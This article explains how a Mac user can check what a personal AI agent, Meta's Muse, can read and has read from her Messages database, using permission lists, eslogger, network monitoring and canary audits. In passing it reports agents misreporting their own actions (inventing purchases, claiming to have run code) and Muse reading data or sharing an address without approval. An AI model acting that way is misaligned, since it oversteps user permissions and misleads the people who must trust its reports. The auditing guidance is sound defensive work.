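macOS 27.3 may already contain something close to this. In the first beta, pdfu found an unfinished feature called Private Folders, which would give an app access to one protected location. IBTimes UK reports 9to5Mac's doubt that it could cover the folder that holds the Messages database. The second beta's folder choice resembles the same idea, but it is still unclear whether Alice can choose the Messages folder and nothing else. If she can, Apple will have supplied the permission that Clay said didn't exist.

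Even without that, the folder choice should help people whose agents only need documents. According to article summaries in The Eclectic Light Company's *TCC*, protected folders are widely misunderstood, so users give apps Full Disk Access unnecessarily.

#### A permission for one conversation

To let an app read only Alice's conversation with Bob, macOS would have to read chat.db itself and pass the app just that thread. Another file permission wouldn't be enough, because chat.db holds other conversations too. The Open panel similarly gives an app only the file that Alice picks. On the iPhone, users can also share selected photos or contacts with an app instead of the whole collection.

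Alice would choose Bob's thread in a window controlled by macOS, and the agent would receive those messages. A hidden instruction could then expose only that thread. Apple could also let her choose a date range, which would limit the exposure to the 60 messages the task needs.

However, many tasks people want these agents to do involve every conversation. An agent can't find the friend who mentioned a flight if Alice first has to tell it which friend that was. Some users would select all their conversations, which would again let the agent read all their messages. For those tasks, a permission for all messages is probably the narrowest that works, perhaps with the option to exclude a few conversations.

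These limits also help Bob, because they reduce how much of his writing an agent can reach. None of them would notify him that Alice had used an agent. Apple's October post mentions the other people in a conversation, but the new controls request permission only from the Mac's owner.

### The iPhone and the Digital Markets Act

The iPhone has no Full Disk Access permission, so Alice can't let ChatGPT read her Messages history there. She would have to copy Bob's texts or take screenshots of them. This protects her from making a bad decision about access and from being pressured into one. It also means Apple alone decides which assistant can work with her messages.

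ifun.de reports that some observers suspect Apple's Full Disk Access warnings also serve its business, as a defence against competitors' increasingly powerful AI tools. Version 27.3 of macOS also lets Apple's own assistant, Siri AI, carry out more complex actions in Messages, Calendar and Photos, according to TecnoAndroid. Siri AI is part of the system, so users presumably don't see a screen warning that the Mac can't protect them from it. That doesn't make the warnings about other agents wrong, and Apple had been tightening these controls long before anyone sold a personal agent.

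Gruber writes that the EU wants to use its Digital Markets Act to force Apple to give third-party apps access to mail and encrypted messages on the iPhone. The law, Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, is more general. Article 6(7) requires the largest platform companies to give other firms free and effective interoperability with the same operating-system features that their own services use. It doesn't mention message histories. It also allows a company to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system, if it can justify them.

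The European Commission has already applied this article to some message content. In March 2025, it specified how Apple must open nine iOS features to other companies' devices. One of them is notifications, so that another maker's smartwatch can show the same ones as an Apple Watch. A notification may contain the text of a message, but it doesn't give the watch access to years of past messages.

The maker of an agent could try to extend the argument from watches to assistants. If Siri can search Alice's messages on her iPhone, the maker could claim the same feature under Article 6(7), and Apple could answer that it must refuse in order to protect the system. Apple's answer would be harder to defend if the maker requested access to only one conversation that Alice had picked than if it requested access to all of them.

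The Commission brought iOS under these rules in 2023 and iPadOS in 2024. Its decisions don't cover macOS, so they give agent makers no basis for challenging the new Full Disk Access screen.

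## How to check what an agent can read and has read

Apple's new warning appears only before a user grants Full Disk Access. If Alice granted it months ago, she needs another way to check whether her agent has kept to its limits. She has four separate questions to answer: which permissions the agent has, whether it could open a particular file, whether it did open it, and whether any of the contents left her Mac. In the dispute over Muse, Meta mostly answered the question about permissions, while Jason Aten wanted to know how his conversation had reached Meta's agent.

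### Which permissions the agent has

Any user can open the Full Disk Access list in System Settings to see which apps have the permission now. The list doesn't show which apps had it in the past, or access that an agent gets through a terminal. An app can also have unrestricted access to a protected folder without appearing in the Files & Folders list, as The Eclectic Light Company points out.

The databases behind these lists also record when each entry last changed. Idan distinguishes two of them in *New TCC Modify syestem extension event doesn't send svent*, on Apple's developer forum. The system database, in /Library/Application Support/com.apple.TCC, holds Full Disk Access decisions for the whole Mac, and System Integrity Protection stops programs from editing it. Each user also has a database for permissions such as the microphone and the Desktop folder. Alice can read the system database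 with the sqlite3 command from a terminal that has Full Disk Access. Entries don't include earlier changes, so if she granted the permission in August and withdrew it in September, she will find only the September change.

On a work Mac, the employer can also grant permissions through a configuration profile, a file of settings that its management software installs. Alice can look for profiles under Device Management in System Settings. Elastic's documentation for a security alert, *TCC Privacy Permission Change Detected*, warns that profiles commonly trigger the alert and that macOS updates may also reset or change permissions. A new permission in the log therefore doesn't prove that the employee granted it.

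A profile doesn't show which connectors the employee has turned on inside an agent or which online accounts she has linked to it. Columbus found that companies' security teams had no single place to see what Muse could access. By then, people had downloaded it 2.5 million times in 13 days.

### Whether the agent could open the file

The direct test is to attempt a read that should fail, but the result applies only to the program that makes the attempt. If Alice types `head -c 16 ~/Library/Messages/chat.db` into Terminal, she should see either "SQLite format 3", the opening characters of any SQLite database, or the error "Operation not permitted". Either result shows only whether Terminal can read the file. She could also try the Messages folder in Insent, the small test app from earlier sections, whose current version accepts any folder path, according to The Eclectic Light Company. A refusal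 would show that the protection works on her Mac, but not that it applies to her agent.

To test an agent that runs commands, she can ask it to run the same line and look at the command's output, not the model's description of it. This doesn't work with Muse, because its terminal commands run on Meta's server. To test an agent like that, she has to use its Messages feature and watch what happens.

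The result can be wrong if Alice doesn't restart the agent after changing Full Disk Access. The restart is necessary even when she turns access off, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025). The result can also be wrong if she chooses a folder in the agent's Open panel during the test, because this gives the agent access that the settings don't control.

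If a test read succeeds, the agent could have opened the file at that moment, but it may never have done so. A failed read applies only to the file tested, so a copy of the user's messages exported to another folder needs its own test.

### What the agent opened

Endpoint Security, the mechanism that lets security products block file operations, also reports those operations. mranv's *Apple Endpoint Security Framework* lists two events for opening a file, AUTH_OPEN and NOTIFY_OPEN. With AUTH_OPEN, macOS waits for the security product to allow or refuse the operation, while NOTIFY_OPEN only reports it.

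A developer needs an entitlement from Apple to build a monitor on these events, and the monitor must run as root with Full Disk Access. Alice can avoid the entitlement by using eslogger, a command that comes with macOS. Running `sudo eslogger open clone copyfile` records each time a program opens or copies a file, along with the paths of the program and the file. To run it, she needs an administrator password and a terminal with Full Disk Access. She shouldn't start the agent from the same terminal app, because the agent would inherit the terminal's access and invalidate the test.

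The output is enormous, so she should filter it for "chat.db". That filter also matches chat.db-wal, the file where SQLite stores recent changes before merging them into the main database. The log shows that a program opened the database, but not how many messages it read, and it doesn't include anything that happened before she started recording. If the agent gets messages through a helper, the log lists the helper as the program that opened the database.

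The system log also records permission checks. In the extracts that The Eclectic Light Company reproduces, TCC records which permission it is checking, and the attribution chain gives the requesting program's identifier, process number and path. But The Eclectic Light Company found no informative log entries when an app used access gained through the Open panel. The only trace is the com.apple.macl marker on the folder, which is hard to interpret.

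#### The TCC events in macOS 15.4

macOS 15.4, released in March 2025, added an Endpoint Security event called tcc_modify. Before that, security tools had to search the system log for messages that Apple could reword or remove at any time. Objective-See tested the event on a beta version and printed what it contained. When the tester gave Full Disk Access to a security tool called KnockKnock, the event recorded the permission, the app's identifier, the result ("Allowed") and the reason (the user had set it in the settings). Withdrawing the permission produced the same entry with the result "Denied".

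In Aten's case, a saved event would have shown when Muse received Full Disk Access, but not whether Muse then read anything. macOS sends the event when a permission changes, not when an app uses it. An agent that was granted access a year ago could open chat.db every minute without triggering another event.

The event can also name the wrong program. When Objective-See ran the JokerSpy malware from Terminal, the malware's check for the Accessibility permission triggered an event that named Terminal but not JokerSpy. The event's type can be misleading too. Apple's *es_tcc_event_type_t* defines "modify" as a change to an existing record, but a test with KnockKnock produced "modify" where the tester had expected "create". An investigator therefore can't infer from "modify" alone that the app already had the permission.

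Idan reports another gap, in which someone with root access and Full Disk Access can add a permission by editing the user database directly, without triggering an event. Quinn, the Apple engineer who answered, thought such edits were possible only with System Integrity Protection off. Even if Idan is right, the gap doesn't extend to Full Disk Access, which is recorded in the system database.

### What left the Mac

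A network monitor shows which program connected to which address, when, and how much it sent. macOS has a simple one, nettop, that Alice can run in Terminal. It can't show her what the agent sent, because the connection is encrypted. A programmer could route the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, though some apps won't connect through one.

The amount of data an agent uploads can still help rule out what it sent. Alice's whole message history is about 300 megabytes, which compression might shrink to 75. If the agent uploaded only 5 megabytes all day, it almost certainly didn't send the whole history that day. It could have sent this week's messages from the thread with Bob, since they come to about 120 kilobytes and would be hard to notice among screenshots and ordinary requests. It could also have uploaded the history in small pieces over several weeks, which one day's total can't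 rule out.

The vendor's servers have the best record of what data reached them, but only the vendor can search it. Alice can export her conversations, or request her data if the law where she lives gives her that right. She may get the text the service saved for her, but not necessarily the internal logs that show when a connector ran and what it fetched.

### Why asking the agent doesn't settle it

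The easiest check is for a user to ask the agent whether it has read her messages, but Meta rejected the explanation about notifications that Muse gave when asked.

A language model produces answers from its training and the text it is given, which may include a record of the tools it has called. Suppose ordinary code in the app copies new rows from chat.db every hour, and another part of the service turns them into the note "Bob is keeping last year's phone". If the model receives only the note, with no record of its source, it may produce a plausible guess when asked where the note came from. The conversation also doesn't show whether Full Disk Access is on, unless the app checks and passes on the result.

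Experiments have found that models also misreport what they did themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models began choosing (A) even when it was wrong, and their justifications almost never mentioned the pattern. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

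In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce examined the OpenAI model's claims about its own actions. The model repeatedly said it had run code when it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned this, it often defended the claim by inventing more details, including a laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

These models are all old, and none of the experiments tested a personal agent's statements about file access. Newer models may well do better, but the problem still occurs in products. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report on posts by Meta employees who said Muse had invented purchases.

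An agent's claim that it has or hasn't read the messages is therefore very weak evidence on its own. Its answer can be good evidence if it contains something the agent couldn't have known without reading them.

### A full audit with canaries

A canary is a recognisable piece of planted data whose appearance elsewhere proves that someone or something read it. For a Messages test, it should look like ordinary conversation but contain a detail nobody could guess. Alice might ask Bob to text her that his cousin's boat is called Marzipan 4471. If she picks the word at random from a list of 7,776 and adds four random digits, there are about 78 million possible names. She can then ask the agent what the boat is called without revealing the name.

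She needs new canaries for every stage of the test, because the agent may remember the old ones. In each stage, Bob should send her one canary, and she should send him another from her phone. If the agent can report only Bob's canary, it may have read a notification, since her own text produces no banner. If it can report both, the Messages database is a much more likely source. Another canary, sent a week before the audit, can show whether the agent also reads older messages.

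Alice should use a spare Mac, signed in to an Apple account created for the test, so that a failure doesn't expose her real conversations. No other agent should be running on it. The procedure for each stage is:

1. Write down the time, the versions of macOS and the agent, and both settings (Full Disk Access and the Messages connector).
2. Quit the agent, make the change for this stage, and reopen it, except where the table says that it keeps running.
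3. Start eslogger and the network monitor.
4. Send the two new canaries and wait until both appear in Messages on the Mac.
5. Ask about each canary in a new conversation, and save the replies.
6. Leave the agent running overnight without mentioning messages, then save the logs.

The last step matters because Muse brought up Aten's conversation unprompted. Someone who only asks the agent questions would miss what it reads in the background.

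The table gives the expected results if macOS and the agent both work as their makers describe. The stages are in a sensible order for running them.

| Stage | Does the agent open chat.db? | Does it know the new canaries? | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Disk Access off, connector off | No | No | Access through another program, a fault in macOS, or a copy stored elsewhere |
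| Both on | Yes | Yes | The test isn't working, so a "no" at any other stage means little |
| Full Disk Access on, connector off | No | No | The agent doesn't respect its own switch |
| Connector on, Full Disk Access just turned off, agent still running | Perhaps | Perhaps | Neither result is a fault, because the change needs a restart |
| The same settings after a restart | No, macOS refuses | No | Access through another program, a fault in macOS, or a copy stored elsewhere |
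| The same settings, but started from a terminal with Full Disk Access | Yes | Yes | macOS isn't applying the terminal's permission to the agent |

#### Reading the results

The file log and the canary results have to be interpreted together. If the agent can report both canaries but only Messages has opened chat.db, the text reached the agent some other way, perhaps from the screen or another device. If the agent opens chat.db but doesn't report the canaries, it may have read them without using them. If the connector is off, the agent may also have opened the file just to check whether it has Full Disk Access, as some apps do with protected files. A single brief opening at launch would fit that explanation, but hourly openings, each followed by an upload, would not.

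A refused attempt in the first stage also deserves attention, because it means the agent tried to open the messages while its connector was off, even though macOS blocked the attempt.

The stage with Full Disk Access on and the connector off matters most for Muse, because only Meta's code enforces the connector setting. If the agent opens the database at this stage and can then repeat the canaries, Alice has reproduced the fault Aten may have encountered.

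Muse disables its Messages options while Full Disk Access is off, according to Cadena 3, so Alice has to turn on Full Disk Access, then the Messages options, and then withdraw Full Disk Access. She should also note whether Muse's settings still show the connector as on afterwards, which is what Aten says he found.

If the agent can repeat the new canaries after the restart, Alice should check whether it got them through her phone or an online account before she concludes that macOS failed to block it.

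For the last stage, she quits the agent and starts it from a terminal that has Full Disk Access. She can start a command-line agent by typing its name, but for a desktop app she has to type the full path of the program inside the app's bundle. The open command launches the app much as double-clicking does, and macOS then treats the app as responsible for its own requests. No tcc_modify event should appear, since no permission has changed. For comparison, she can repeat the stage from a terminal without Full Disk Access, where the read should fail.

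This audit covers only one database, chat.db. According to Constantin, the internal posts at Meta also described Muse reading chats in Signal, which keeps its own encrypted database, and posting bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents. The eslogger filter for chat.db would have missed both, so anyone who also wants to check access to Signal or bank statements has to plant canaries there too.

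### What vendors offer as proof

Alice can't inspect Meta's servers, so for that part she depends on what Meta provides. Meta's launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), promises "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do". If the trail is that complete, it should settle many disputes. In one case described by NDTV Profit, the YouTuber Matt Robb said Muse had given his address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and agreed to a pickup he never approved. The buyer arrived while he was away. The trail should show what Muse sent and whether Robb approved it. Meta was reportedly examining the case.

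It is less clear whether the trail includes reading. Sending an email is clearly an agent action, but copying new messages in the background may not count as one. Alice can test this in the stage of the audit with both settings on, because eslogger shows her when Muse opened chat.db. If the trail has no entry for that time, it doesn't record everything that matters to her. If it has one, she still knows only that Meta's software reports the reads it is supposed to make.

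Meta also advertises Sentinel, a separate agent that has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Sentinel runs beside Muse on Meta's server. It may stop Muse from passing Bob's texts to a stranger, but by then the texts have already left Alice's Mac. Meta's description doesn't suggest that Sentinel decides what the Mac app may upload to that server.

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) is a technical account meant to show readers how far they can trust the agent in practice. A document like this can help readers work out what to test, but it can't show what happened on one Mac in September. Several rows of the table above come from Meta's own description of its settings.

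#### Bug bounties

Meta pays outsiders who find security flaws in Muse. WIRED reports a maximum reward of $130,000 for the public programme. Multiplayer.it's *Corsa contro il tempo per un bug da 300.000 dollari* reports $300,000 for a flaw that lets someone use access to Muse to get into Meta's production services or internal networks. The two figures may refer to different categories or dates.

Rewards of that size attract skilled people, and serious flaws do occur. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. No test on Alice's Mac could have found it. According to Multiplayer.it, the repair campaign began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch.

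A bounty is less useful to someone in the position of Aten, who had one surprising suggestion and no logs. In the scope it published before Muse's launch, Meta asks for reports that demonstrate a privacy or security issue in its language models. A tester who reproduced the fault during the third stage of the audit would have a much stronger report.

#### Outside audits

Meta planned to add a version called Muse Confidential VM later in 2026, in which only the user holds the key to the data on the server. WIRED reports that selected security firms will get the source code for regular audits. Meta will also publish the finished programs and a transparency log, a public record that lets users check that they are connected to the genuine software. These measures would be much better evidence than Meta's own assurance. But at launch, only company policy stopped employees from looking at users'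 data, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*, and Meta had given no date for the audits.

Meta set a good precedent with Private Inference, a WhatsApp feature that processes encrypted messages with AI on secure servers. Before launching it, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine it. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several vulnerabilities that broke the feature's privacy promise, all of which Meta has patched. Trail of Bits published the audit, so outsiders can judge what it covered.

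An audit of Confidential VM would cover the server and could show that Meta's staff can't read what arrives there. But the Mac app decides what to send, so Alice would want the auditors to check that code too. If stronger encryption kept Meta from seeing the data, Meta also couldn't check afterwards whether a user's messages had arrived. The user would need a readable log of her own, which Meta would have to design.

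### How far a result can be trusted

An audit covers one version of the agent in one configuration. An update can change what the app reads, and a vendor can change the model or the code on its servers without updating the app. After each app or macOS update, Alice could repeat the two stages with the connector off, which are quick and test the limits she depends on.

A short test can miss a rare fault. If an agent wrongly reads messages in 5% of its sessions, a test of ten sessions will miss the fault about 60% of the time. A tester would need 59 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone testing at home won't run that many by hand, but a vendor or a security firm could automate the test.

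Hostile software is harder to check, because it might interfere with the test. In June 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that an attacker with only a standard account could switch off some of the monitoring software that companies install on Macs.

The most serious limit is that records of past activity may not exist. eslogger records nothing until someone starts it, and macOS deletes old entries from the system log, often within days. Reece found it very hard to work out afterwards what had happened on Aten's Mac, and better tools couldn't have recovered records that nobody kept. If an agent mentions information it shouldn't have, Alice should save the evidence before she changes any settings. She can copy the existing system log into an archive with `sudo log collect`. She should also take a screenshot of the agent's message and of both settings, copy the agent's own files, and write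 down the time. She should then turn off Full Disk Access.
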